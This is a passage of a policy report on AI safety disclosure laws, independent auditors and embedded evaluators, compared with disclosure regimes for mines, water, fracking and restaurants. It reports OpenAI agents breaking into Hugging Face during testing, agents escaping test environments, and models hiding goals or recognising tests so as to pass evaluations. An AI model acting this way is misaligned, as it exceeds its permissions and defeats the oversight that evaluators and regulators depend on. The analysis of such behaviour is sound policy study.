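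Any employee can now report a false safety claim to the state with legal protection, so "illusion" goes too far. The criticism is fairer for dangers that don't involve breaking a rule. To be sure of protection when reporting one, a covered employee would have to judge whether it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident, which may be impossible for a new kind of model. New York's general whistleblower law, by contrast, covers significant harm to even one person.

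It is also unclear how many employees are covered, and a court may have to decide. LawAI suggests that the term might include anyone who works on information security, because stealing a model's weights can be a critical safety incident if it causes loss of property. But the enacted definition covers such thefts only if they lead to death or injury, which weakens that argument for a broad reading.

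A large developer must give monthly updates to anyone who makes a report through its anonymous internal channel and tell its board about reports and responses every quarter, so executives would find it harder to bury a complaint. But a covered employee can use the channel with a good-faith belief, while protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. Someone who reported an honest but weakly supported worry might have no claim under SB 53 if their name leaked.

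The penalties for retaliation are small by these companies' standards. The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 per violation, a hundredth of SB 53's maximum fine for breaking its publication rules. An employee can also sue, and the employer then bears the burden of proof. Lawyers disagree about what the employee could win. LawAI says damages would be available, but Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* says the law doesn't provide for compensatory or punitive damages and predicts costly litigation over the question.

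### California's audit laws

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws that regulate independent auditors. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to "new audit requirements".

SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to set up a process for designating "independent verification organisations". These are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI models' risks and identifying suitable methods for doing so. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the agency must also convene working groups to help identify standards, and each designated organisation must report yearly to the agency and the legislature.

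The bill had been much more ambitious. An early version would have let private bodies certify models, and courts would have presumed that a developer sued over harm from a certified model had taken reasonable care. By July 2026 the bill instead proposed a seven-member state commission. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the commission would have published a minimum standard for complying with state law and an advanced one for safety, including criteria for whether a model's level of risk was appropriate.

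Amendments on August 24 removed the commission and its standards, and made clear that audits were voluntary. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, welcomed those changes but still opposed the bill. It objected that courts hearing a claim of harm could treat an audit under one of the "identified standards" as relevant, which might push companies to get audits for their own protection. That pressure may be the law's best chance of affecting developers. The group also complained, reasonably, that the bill set no minimum experience for the organisations and did not require anyone to validate their methods.

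AB 1405, which deals with auditors' conduct, requires the agency to open a public registry by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. A late version of California's SB 813 defines such an audit as an assessment of the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. That seems to include checking whether a developer followed its SB 53 framework.

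Under the independence rules described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor may not take on a client if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and may not seek or accept a job with the client during the audit. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry. An earlier version also barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months before or after an audit. The final summary has no such period, so an auditor might be able to join a company right after auditing it.

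Illinois will require yearly audits of large developers from January 2028, a year before California's registry has to open. Firms that no state has vetted may therefore carry out the first compulsory audits.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The most extensive outside access now comes from private agreements. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six evaluators had company equipment, desks and internal tools. Anthropic said it wanted to narrow the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. It also works with the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish.

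OpenAI followed in mid-November, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope.

The companies' power over what METR publishes has changed within a few months:

| METR's work | What the company can do to the published text |
|---|---|
| Test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it |
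| Review of part of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report | Anthropic could veto it or redact any part |
| Team at Anthropic, from October 2026 | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Team at OpenAI, from November 2026 | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |

The first two rows come from statements METR published with its results. METR (2026) disclosed the approval requirement at the top of its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic redacted nothing and that its comments changed none of the reviewers' conclusions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) confirms that Anthropic can't veto reports under the new terms.

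Giving up the veto matters most when the findings are bad. A company that can block a report has no reason to do so while the results are favourable, so the lack of redactions under the old terms is weak evidence of what would have happened if the results had been bad. Companies can still hide a lot through redactions, depending on what counts as sensitive. METR reduces this problem by stating whether a company removed anything that mattered to METR's conclusions, as it did in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

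One case from August shows what an evaluator can add. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. The evaluator, METR, calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

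Anthropic's sentence was probably accurate, and a court would be unlikely to call it materially misleading under SB 53. A reader of the public report would still have got the wrong impression, and only someone who had seen the private version could have pointed this out. The public can't check METR's judgement either, because much of the evidence remains redacted.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR.

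Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced the new terms, which answer part of the complaint by removing the veto. The point about revocation still stands, because Anthropic invited METR and could presumably end the arrangement, while a bank can't dismiss its examiners. SB 53's whistleblower protections also don't cover embedded evaluators, so they depend on their contracts if they want to tell the state something the company would rather keep quiet. But METR has published unwelcome findings about both companies, which is some evidence that social ties haven't silenced it.

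### What testing can't establish

Even a fully independent evaluator may be unable to verify some claims. In a position paper from May 2026, Seth and Sankarapu argue that laws now require evidence that a model has no hidden goals, while evaluators mostly observe how it behaves. They define the "audit gap" as the difference between the access that each law's evidence seems to require and the access that evaluators routinely have. They give SB 53 their worst rating, which means that evaluators can't close the gap with tools already in wide use, and give the EU's Article 55 a middle rating.

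The argument starts from a reading of the law that doesn't fit SB 53 well. The statute doesn't require a developer to show that its model has no hidden goal, and a developer could comply by reporting that its tests were inconclusive. Seth and Sankarapu accept that a company can satisfy a law without anyone being able to verify the underlying claim. In California, however, this means the gap is between what readers may infer from a safety report and what the report can support. Their reading fits the EU Code better, since a signatory may proceed only if it judges the risk of losing control acceptable. But even the Code requires a judgement about risk, not proof that a danger is absent.

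Their technical premise, that tests can't distinguish a model with a hidden goal from one without, is true if the model hides its goal perfectly, but a test can provide evidence about other models. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden goal, and that a model without one always passes. If a model with a hidden goal would pass only half the time, a pass lowers the chance to about 5%. If a model with a hidden goal can usually recognise a test and would pass 95% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9.5%. Passing a behavioural test therefore becomes weaker evidence as models get better at recognising tests, but a failure remains informative.

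Seth and Sankarapu also want evaluators to examine models' internal workings. In experiments they cite, linear probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity) caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But if one response in 1,000 were deceptive, the probe would still raise about ten false alarms for every real one. The experiments also used scenarios in which researchers knew which answers were deceptive, and a hidden goal that nobody has thought of may look different. Seth and Sankarapu say that these methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap alone.

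Their rating of SB 53 may also be out of date. They counted only the access that evaluators routinely had in 2024 and 2025 and left out one-off arrangements. The agreements of autumn 2026 go further, and Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, specialises in studying what happens inside models. Whether these agreements narrow the gap depends on whether evaluators can run their own experiments on a model's internal activity or can only use the company's tools and read its documents. The term "employee-like access" doesn't make this clear.

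## What have disclosure laws achieved in other industries?

Disclosure laws have improved safety in several industries, usually where companies had to publish specific facts and somebody could penalize them for a bad record. Mining companies, water suppliers and fracking companies all seem to have behaved better after such laws took effect. Laws that only require a written statement, such as Britain's law on modern slavery, show much less sign of progress. The closest precedent for requiring a safety framework is a group of American state laws that made factories write pollution-prevention plans. Emissions fell faster at those factories, but they also had to report their emissions in pounds.

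### How publishing information can change conduct

A disclosure law usually works only if publication leads someone to act, because the law doesn't prohibit the harmful conduct itself. Somebody has to read the information, tell careful companies from careless ones, and have some way to penalize the careless ones. Customers can switch to a competitor, investors can sell their shares, and neighbours can protest or lobby for a ban. Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2025), in *Internalizing Externalities*, compare this pressure to an implicit tax on pollution. Managers who expect such pressure may improve their practices in advance.

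Disclosure can also work even if no outsider reads it, because a company that has to measure something to publish it may discover a problem and fix it.

Some economists have argued that good companies will disclose even without a legal requirement, forcing nearly all the others to follow. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, trace this "unravelling" argument to papers that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981. Suppose five firms sell products of quality 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each firm knows its own quality, but customers know only the range and pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If every firm stays silent, customers expect the average, which is 3. The firms with quality 4 and 5 can then charge more by proving their quality, and once they do, the average quality of the silent firms falls.

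| Firms still silent | Quality customers expect from a silent firm | Firms that gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | None |

In the end only the worst firm has no reason to disclose, and customers can infer its quality from its silence.

As Jin and Leslie note, the result depends on customers being able to verify the information at no cost. If it cost a firm 0.75 to prove its quality, firm 2 would earn 1.25 by disclosing and 1.5 by staying silent, so neither firm 1 nor firm 2 would disclose. If customers can't check claims at all, firm 1 can also claim to be a 5. Customers then go back to expecting 3 from every firm, and firm 5 earns nothing extra for its better product.

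A ban on false statements, like the one in SB 53, only partly solves this problem. It deters firm 1 from inventing a test result, but all five firms could truthfully write that they apply the safeguards they consider appropriate. A duty to publish may even make evasion harder to spot, because no firm is then obviously silent.

The argument also assumes that customers pay for quality because they suffer when it is poor, as they do with a bad meal. Catastrophic risk from AI is more like pollution, because most victims of an engineered pandemic would not be customers of the AI developer whose model helped cause it.

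### Mines, drinking water and fracking

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mine owners that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, to include their mines' injuries and safety citations in those reports. The law offers an unusually clean test of disclosure because the mine-safety agency had already been posting these records on its website. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners had to include the records in their reports with mines whose owners did not.

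Mine-safety citations fell by about 11% and injuries by 13%, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, a summary from the university where most of the researchers worked. Productivity fell by 0.9%, which suggests that the companies did something costly to improve safety. Mines report their own injuries, so part of the drop in injuries could be under-reporting. But citations, which government inspectors issue, also fell.

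The same facts seem to have mattered more once investors saw them. An "imminent danger order" signals a particularly serious breach. When a company reported one in a financial filing, mutual funds' ownership of the company fell more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the agency's website. The typical share-price reaction to a citation was also 1.4 percentage points worse.

Drinking-water reports had larger effects, but the reason is less clear. In 1996 Congress required local water suppliers to give customers a yearly report listing any violations of federal standards. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003 and estimated that larger utilities, which had to mail the reports to customers, reduced their total violations by 30% to 44%.

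In a national follow-up, *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023) used records from more than 46,000 suppliers and found a similar drop in violations of health standards, of about a third. The improvement lasted for at least the four years they could observe. Suppliers that had to mail the report did not clearly improve more than those that only had to publish it in a newspaper, and customers' politics, race and income made no detectable difference.

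Baker and colleagues think the most likely explanation for these results is that suppliers learned from compiling the reports and improved their procedures, though the researchers had no data on what suppliers did internally. The results don't fit the idea that angry customers forced the change, because almost every water supplier is a local monopoly and customers can't switch. If Baker and colleagues are right, AI developers might also learn something by writing down their risk assessments. But an AI developer can write a framework without measuring anything new, whereas a water supplier has to compare its measurements with legal limits.

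The water studies have weaknesses. Congress imposed the reports on all these suppliers at once, as part of a larger overhaul of the law, so other changes may explain some of the national decline. A government audit estimated that states correctly passed on only 76% of health violations to the federal database. Earlier research found suppliers choosing their samples to avoid detecting violations, and Baker and colleagues could not check for this nationally. They did rule out one kind of gaming, in which suppliers add disinfectant to kill more bacteria but create more carcinogenic by-products, because violations of the limits on those by-products did not rise.

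The fracking study avoids some of these problems because it doesn't rely on companies' own figures. Between 2010 and 2015, many American states began requiring oil and gas companies to disclose where they fracked and which chemicals they injected, mostly through a shared online registry. Bonetti and colleagues examined 325,351 measurements of river and lake water in 16 states from 2006 to 2019. They tracked four salts found in high concentrations in fracking wastewater, and compared areas with fracking to nearby areas without it, before and after each state's law took effect.

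Salt concentrations fell by 9% to 14%, although the change in one of the four salts was generally not statistically significant. Spills and leaks also became less likely. The improvement was greater in counties with a local newspaper or environmental group, and in areas where publicly traded companies owned more of the wells. Protests and local news coverage increased after the laws took effect, which supports the researchers' view that public pressure drove the change.

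The companies improved something they didn't have to disclose. The laws covered the chemicals that went into a well, but most of the pollution came from badly handled wastewater. It was also hard to trace a polluted stream to a particular company. But residents could see who was drilling near them and could campaign for tighter rules or a ban. A disclosure law can therefore work without requiring companies to disclose the exact outcome that matters, if it draws the attention of people with some power over them.

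### The dispute over restaurant grades

For years, the most influential evidence for disclosure came from restaurants in Los Angeles County. In January 1998, after a television report on filthy kitchens, the county began giving restaurants hygiene grades to display in their windows. Jin and Leslie found that inspection scores rose by about 5%. Restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than those with a B, whereas hygiene had made no difference to revenue before the grades were introduced. Hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%.

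Some cities in the county initially let restaurants decide whether to display their grade cards, and hygiene there improved almost as much as where display was compulsory. We would expect this from the unravelling argument, since an official inspector had verified each grade and every card had the same format. But Jin and Leslie cautioned that restaurants may have expected the cards to become compulsory.

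The illness result has not held up. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) extended the five years of hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009. They found that southern California had suffered the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history shortly before grading began, and that admissions had been falling since 1994. They also found the same "effect" when they applied the original method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading policies, and it disappeared when they corrected the statistical model.

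In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that illness had fallen in Los Angeles compared with northern and central California. They accepted that it had not fallen significantly compared with the rest of southern California, and suggested that the benefits of grading might have spread to nearby counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, found this implausible because admissions fell just as quickly in the San Diego region, and San Diego is about as far from Los Angeles as New York is from Hartford. They attributed the outbreak mainly to a single large egg ranch, which later began pasteurising its eggs.

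Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue. But Jin and Leslie had used the illness figures to answer the objection that inspectors might have become more generous once grades affected a restaurant's income. Without those figures, it is hard to know how much cleaner the kitchens became. The Transparency Policy Project reports that Ho's other research found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring by inspectors in New York.

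Some newer evidence favours grades. A study described in Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) found that, after grading began, salmonella infections in the city fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state. A regional outbreak could distort this comparison too, so the finding isn't conclusive.

Leslie warned against applying the restaurant lesson everywhere. He told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that health insurers might change their behaviour to get the best grade even if the grading criteria were not ideal. AI developers could do the same with a published safety benchmark.

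### Slavery statements and privacy policies

A safety framework is more like the statements that large companies publish under the UK's Modern Slavery Act of 2015 than like a hygiene grade. Companies with a turnover of at least £36 million must describe each year what they have done to keep forced labour out of their business and supply chains. Travers Smith's *Modern Slavery Act* explains that the Act lists topics a statement "may" cover, so a company can lawfully address none of them. The government can ask a court to order a company to comply, but has never done so.

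Compliance has been poor even with the Act's formal requirements, such as board approval and a director's signature. According to Walk Free's *Modern slavery laws in the UK and Australia are failing* (2025), only 20% of British statements met the minimum requirements. In Australia, where the law sets stricter requirements and the government gives clearer guidance, the figure was 36%. Walk Free campaigns against slavery and wants tougher laws, but it compiled these figures from the statements themselves.

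Companies that meet the formal requirements of modern slavery reporting laws don't necessarily find much modern slavery. Walk Free and its partners assessed more than 2,000 British and Australian statements, and only 14% of companies reported finding cases. IEMA's *Just one in four global companies disclose finding modern slavery* describes a similar pattern in a benchmark by the investment manager CCLA. Companies scored best for complying with the Modern Slavery Act and official guidance, yet only a quarter disclosed any cases.

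Those numbers are hard to interpret, because a company that reports no forced labour may have a clean supply chain or may not have looked. A diligent company can therefore appear worse than a negligent one. Counts of AI incidents have the same problem, since a developer that monitors its agents closely will probably find more misbehaviour than one that doesn't. These counts are useful for comparing companies only if readers also know how hard each company looked.

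The Act may have done some good. Travers Smith credits it with drawing managers' attention to risks they had neglected, though the firm says companies have often reported more to comply than to manage risk. These figures measure what companies write, so they can't be used to tell whether the Act reduced forced labour.

The British government now wants to tighten the rules. A bill introduced on June 30, 2026 would require every statement to cover six topics, including how the company identifies risks and how effective its measures are. A company without a policy on one of the topics would have to say so and explain why. The maximum penalty would be 1% of turnover or £1 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of £2 billion could be fined £20 million. By late July the bill was before a parliamentary committee, according to Watson Farley & Williams' *Proposed amendments to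 Modern Slavery Act corporate reporting requirements* (2026). Britain may therefore replace the optional content in its 2015 law with a list of compulsory topics similar to SB 53's, with potentially much larger fines.

A California supply-chain law in force since 2012 requires large retailers and manufacturers to disclose to what extent, "if any", they audit suppliers, train staff and take three other steps against forced labour. A company can comply by stating that it does none of these things, and the Attorney General's only remedy under the law is a court order.

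The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats breaking a published privacy policy as a deceptive practice. In 2014, for example, Snapchat settled FTC charges that it had misled users by promising that their messages would disappear. Enforcement gives companies a reason to keep specific promises, but also a reason to write broad policies that reserve the right to do almost anything with users' data. A developer that fears being sued over its safety framework has the same incentive to keep its commitments vague.

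### Factories that had to write a plan

The closest test of plan-writing comes from state laws on toxic chemicals. During the 1990s, 14 American states adopted rules requiring factories to review their use of these chemicals and plan how to reduce pollution. The rules set no strict reduction targets. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, studied whether the rules worked.

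*Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* (Stavins and Miller, 2004) describes research on just over 31,000 factories. Factories that were required to plan reduced their toxic releases more than the others and were more likely to take steps to prevent pollution at its source.

This is encouraging for SB 53, because it suggests that companies may do useful work when the law makes them plan, even if officials don't set the goal. Stavins and Miller also report a model of when planning rules are likely to be more cost-effective than other regulation:

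- the regulated companies differ greatly from one another;
- the risk is hard to measure;
- officials would need a lot of information to write a conventional rule;
- nobody is sure how large the risk is.

Frontier AI may not meet the first of these conditions, because the law covers only a few companies that build broadly similar products, but it meets the others. Under the model, legislators therefore have a reason to choose planning rules for AI, at least over detailed standards that they don't yet know how to write.

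But the evidence that planning works comes from a risk that could be measured. Factories reported their releases in pounds to the federal Toxics Release Inventory, a public database, so managers could see whether a plan was working and outsiders could see whether releases had fallen. An AI developer has no similar figure for the chance that its model will help someone build a weapon.

Even figures in pounds can mislead. Factories had to report a chemical only above certain thresholds, and in Massachusetts up to 40% of the reported decline may have come from factories falling below those thresholds and dropping out of the data. Rankings of factories by their reported releases could be wrong 45% of the time. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* adds that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports,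 so more honest reporting could make pollution appear to increase.

### How the AI laws compare

The successful laws had three features that the slavery statements mostly lack. Companies disclosed countable things, such as injuries, violations or the chemicals in a particular well. They used similar formats, so readers could compare companies. At least some readers, whether investors, customers or neighbours, had power over the company. The water reports are a partial exception to the last point, because suppliers seem to have improved without much outside pressure.

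In most of these cases, somebody outside the company also checked at least part of the information.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countable results | Thresholds need not be measurable; public incident data is anonymised | Similar, but frameworks must go into "detail" | Measurable risk tiers and full test results, mostly confidential |
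| Comparable format | Ten topics, no standard form | Ten topics; the new office could probably add a standard form | Detailed list of contents for reports to the AI Office |
| Readers with power | Attorney General, with fines up to $1 million per violation; customers and the press | Attorney General, with fines up to $3 million for repeat violations; the new office | AI Office, which can fine developers and restrict their models |
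| Outside checks | None required | None required | Outside evaluators, with exceptions; AI Office can test models |

SB 53 does worst on countable results. Readers can check whether a developer has covered all ten topics, much as they can check whether a director signed a slavery statement, but this is weak evidence of safety. The yearly summary of incidents will contain numbers, but it is anonymised, so nobody can use it to compare companies. Mine owners' safety records came to investors' attention through financial filings, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to include safety results in theirs.

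New York has a better chance of producing comparable documents. If its office required every large developer to report the same few figures in the same format, the documents would be more like the mine-safety filings, but the Act does not require the office to do this.

The EU Code comes closest to meeting the conditions, but mainly for the AI Office, which receives most of the material in confidence. Under a similar arrangement, the local newspapers and campaigners who seem to have made fracking disclosure effective would have had little to read. The EU is relying on a regulator instead of public pressure, so the Code's effectiveness depends heavily on whether the AI Office has enough staff and is willing to challenge companies.

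All three regimes also lack the government safety standards that mines, water suppliers and restaurants already had before their disclosure laws. Those laws made existing failures more visible. A mine citation means that an inspector found a breach of a rule that applies to every mine. An AI developer that reports following its framework is reporting compliance with a standard it wrote itself, and a developer with a stricter framework might report more failures. Fracking and the pollution-prevention plans suggest that disclosure and planning can help without a common safety standard, but in both cases researchers could measure the pollution independently or count it in pounds.

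One advantage for AI is that SB 53's main duties apply to only a handful of companies. Few people will read thousands of slavery statements, but a small group of journalists and researchers already follows every major AI developer's framework closely.

### Harms too rare to count

The comparison is weakest for the kind of harm that SB 53 addresses. Mines and water suppliers have accidents and violations every year, so researchers can see whether these become less common. A catastrophe that kills more than 50 people might not happen for decades, even if developers were taking serious risks.

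Suppose a law halved the annual risk of an AI catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, which would be an enormous achievement. The chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe would rise from about 90% to 95%, so legislators would learn almost nothing from a quiet decade about whether the law had worked. Over a century, the chance would rise from about 37% to 61%, so even a hundred quiet years would be weak evidence.

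The restaurant dispute shows that this problem can arise even with much more common harms. Ho and colleagues explain in an earlier version of their study that a few outbreaks cause the vast majority of food-poisoning hospitalisations, so statistical methods that avoided false alarms were too weak to detect even a substantial benefit from the grades. If researchers struggle to measure the effect of hygiene grades in a county with about 20,000 restaurants, they cannot realistically expect to measure a law's effect on catastrophes across five AI companies.

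Researchers would have to count events that come before a catastrophe. For AI, these might include agents escaping a test environment, safeguards failing in an outside evaluation, or developers skipping promised tests. The summer of 2026 showed that such events are common enough to count, but nobody knows how closely their number tracks the risk of a catastrophe. A company could also lower its count by monitoring less, just as a water supplier could record fewer violations by sampling selectively.

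Mine citations are a more reliable warning sign because an inspector can record a hazard before anyone is hurt, whether or not the company wants to find it. SB 53 creates no comparable inspector. The yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could provide a rough equivalent if auditors publish how many of its own commitments each developer broke. However, they would find few violations by developers whose commitments are vague.

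## Should lawmakers go beyond disclosure?

Lawmakers have good reason to go beyond disclosure on security, monitoring and outside checks, where they already know roughly what to require. The case for state-written tests of dangerous abilities is weaker because experts have not agreed on good tests. By late 2026, even the defenders of disclosure were describing it as a starting point, and California's governor, who had vetoed a stricter bill two years earlier, was asking for standards set by the state. Federal preemption and the First Amendment limit what a state can do.

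### Keeping disclosure at the centre

John Bailey argues in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that legislators were right to start with mandatory transparency, because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* makes a similar case for SB 53, arguing that a narrow law leaves companies room to experiment and that timely disclosures give the state the data it needs to address risks as they appear.

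Anthropic's early policy set a three-month testing interval, which the company later extended. If California had written the original interval into law, Anthropic would have had to run worse tests or break the law until the legislature amended it. Several companies trying different intervals will probably find a good one sooner than a legislative committee will.

But the state has to see the results of these experiments, and so far it has seen little. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Cal OES concluded that SB 53 did not require a report. The frameworks that companies wrote for the law also seem to contain fewer firm promises than their voluntary policies. The Reason Foundation acknowledged that the law's value would depend on its execution, which has been poor on this point, mostly because of how legislators drafted the definitions.

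Disclosure has drawbacks too. The R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that detailed transparency reports could expose trade secrets or vulnerabilities and impose heavy compliance burdens. That seems overstated for SB 53 as it stands, since companies can redact both kinds of information. The objection would be stronger if legislators required much more detail.

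### Disclosure as a first step

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also want to start with disclosure, but they expect legislators to use what they learn to write better rules. Their report lists three things California still has to do: strengthen its capacity for evaluation, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates the research that produces its successors.

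Suppose a legislature must choose between two tests for cyberattack risk, one useful and one worthless, and can't tell which is which. Its choice will expire ten years from now, whenever it makes it. If it chooses today, it has a 50% chance of being right and can expect five years of useful testing. If it first spends a year collecting companies' results, nine years remain, so waiting is better if those results raise its chance of choosing correctly above about 56%.

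| Chance of choosing the useful test after a year | Expected years of useful testing |
|---|---|
| 50% (the disclosures taught nothing) | 4.5 |
| 60% | 5.4 |
| 90% | 8.1 |

In this example, a year's delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a correct choice to about 56%, which is a modest requirement. But the example assumes that every year is equally dangerous. Waiting does more harm if the coming year is unusually risky, and it has no benefit if the disclosures are too vague to compare.

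The best objection to this position is that nothing in SB 53 ensures the second step will happen. The law sets no date by which legislators must decide whether disclosure has worked. California did reconsider within about a year, but mainly because of incidents that companies, victims and journalists had made public. SB 53's own reports and summaries do not seem to have prompted the reconsideration.

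### Letting the state set the standard

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Senator Wiener considers California's narrower law a mistake and thinks Newsom should have chosen the original 2024 bill, SB 1047. Even if he is right that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face break-in, a duty to report it would have applied only afterwards. Nobody can say with much confidence whether the bill's audits and safety protocols would have prevented the attack.

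Newsom has moved a long way towards Wiener. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, as Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported. The Government Operations Agency produced an 85-page report in November after consulting Cal OES and four outside experts. Its main recommendations, summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), are that:

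- the state, not the companies, should set baseline safety standards;
- companies should undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment;
- companies should report more incidents and have verified procedures for containing and shutting down their models;
- the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
- the state should have the power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

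The argument for state standards is that if a company is judged only against its own framework, a developer that promises little and keeps its word has a clean record even if its models are unsafe. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) quotes one of the advisers, Rob Reich of Stanford, as saying that the cafeteria at a frontier developer gets more oversight than the company's models. He exaggerated slightly, given the federal and European powers over models, but California has no inspector who applies the same safety rules to every AI developer, as restaurant inspectors apply the same hygiene rules to every kitchen.

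State standards would also have addressed the July break-in more directly. A rule requiring real containment and live monitoring for tests with reduced safeguards would have applied regardless of what OpenAI had written in its framework.

Other recommendations, such as shutdown authority, look harder to carry out. OpenAI says it learned of the attack on Hugging Face only days after it ended, so an official with the power to shut the agents down would not have known to act in time. Shutdown authority therefore depends on monitoring and fast reporting, and it would do little about a model whose weights anyone can download.

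A cap on recursive self-improvement needs a way to measure it. In August, Anthropic and METR differed over how to describe AI's effect on the speed of Anthropic's research. If the state had capped that speedup at a doubling, they might have disagreed about whether Anthropic had reached the cap, and state officials would have needed the expertise to settle the dispute.

The report leaves some difficult choices to the legislature. In the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of endorsements, Charlie Bullock of LawAI praises the recommendations but notes that they don't settle who would select and pay the independent verifiers. If developers do both, the verifiers will have a reason to please them. The scope of the standards is also unclear. The official summary says they would bind all AI companies, which would address Newsom's 2024 complaint that SB 1047 covered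 only the largest models. But AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits, praises a narrower change, under which a company that spends heavily on AI research would count as a large frontier developer regardless of its revenue.

Much now depends on Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January 2027. In September he had not committed to Newsom's measures, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026). By November he was promising to put standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority" into law.

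Newsom said on December 1 that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report and that he would issue an order the following week so agencies could start preparing. He did not name the lawmakers, but Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, points to two relevant proposals, Senator Josh Becker's bill to pace AI development and Senator Jerry McNerney's plan for safety standards and mandatory evaluations. Laws passed in a special session could take effect immediately, though Becerra is more likely than Newsom to call one.

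### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face break-in, it asked California to make the law stricter. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes two additions the company wanted. Developers would have to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information. They would also have to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

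These are sensible requests, and they match what went wrong in July. Both would impose duties to act, so they go beyond disclosure. OpenAI could also expect to benefit from them. The request made the company look responsible when it badly needed to, and one expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it might help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. Darren Kimura, a chief executive in the industry, said that smaller companies might struggle to absorb the costs. OpenAI said its own new safeguards delayed its research and used a meaningful amount of computing power.

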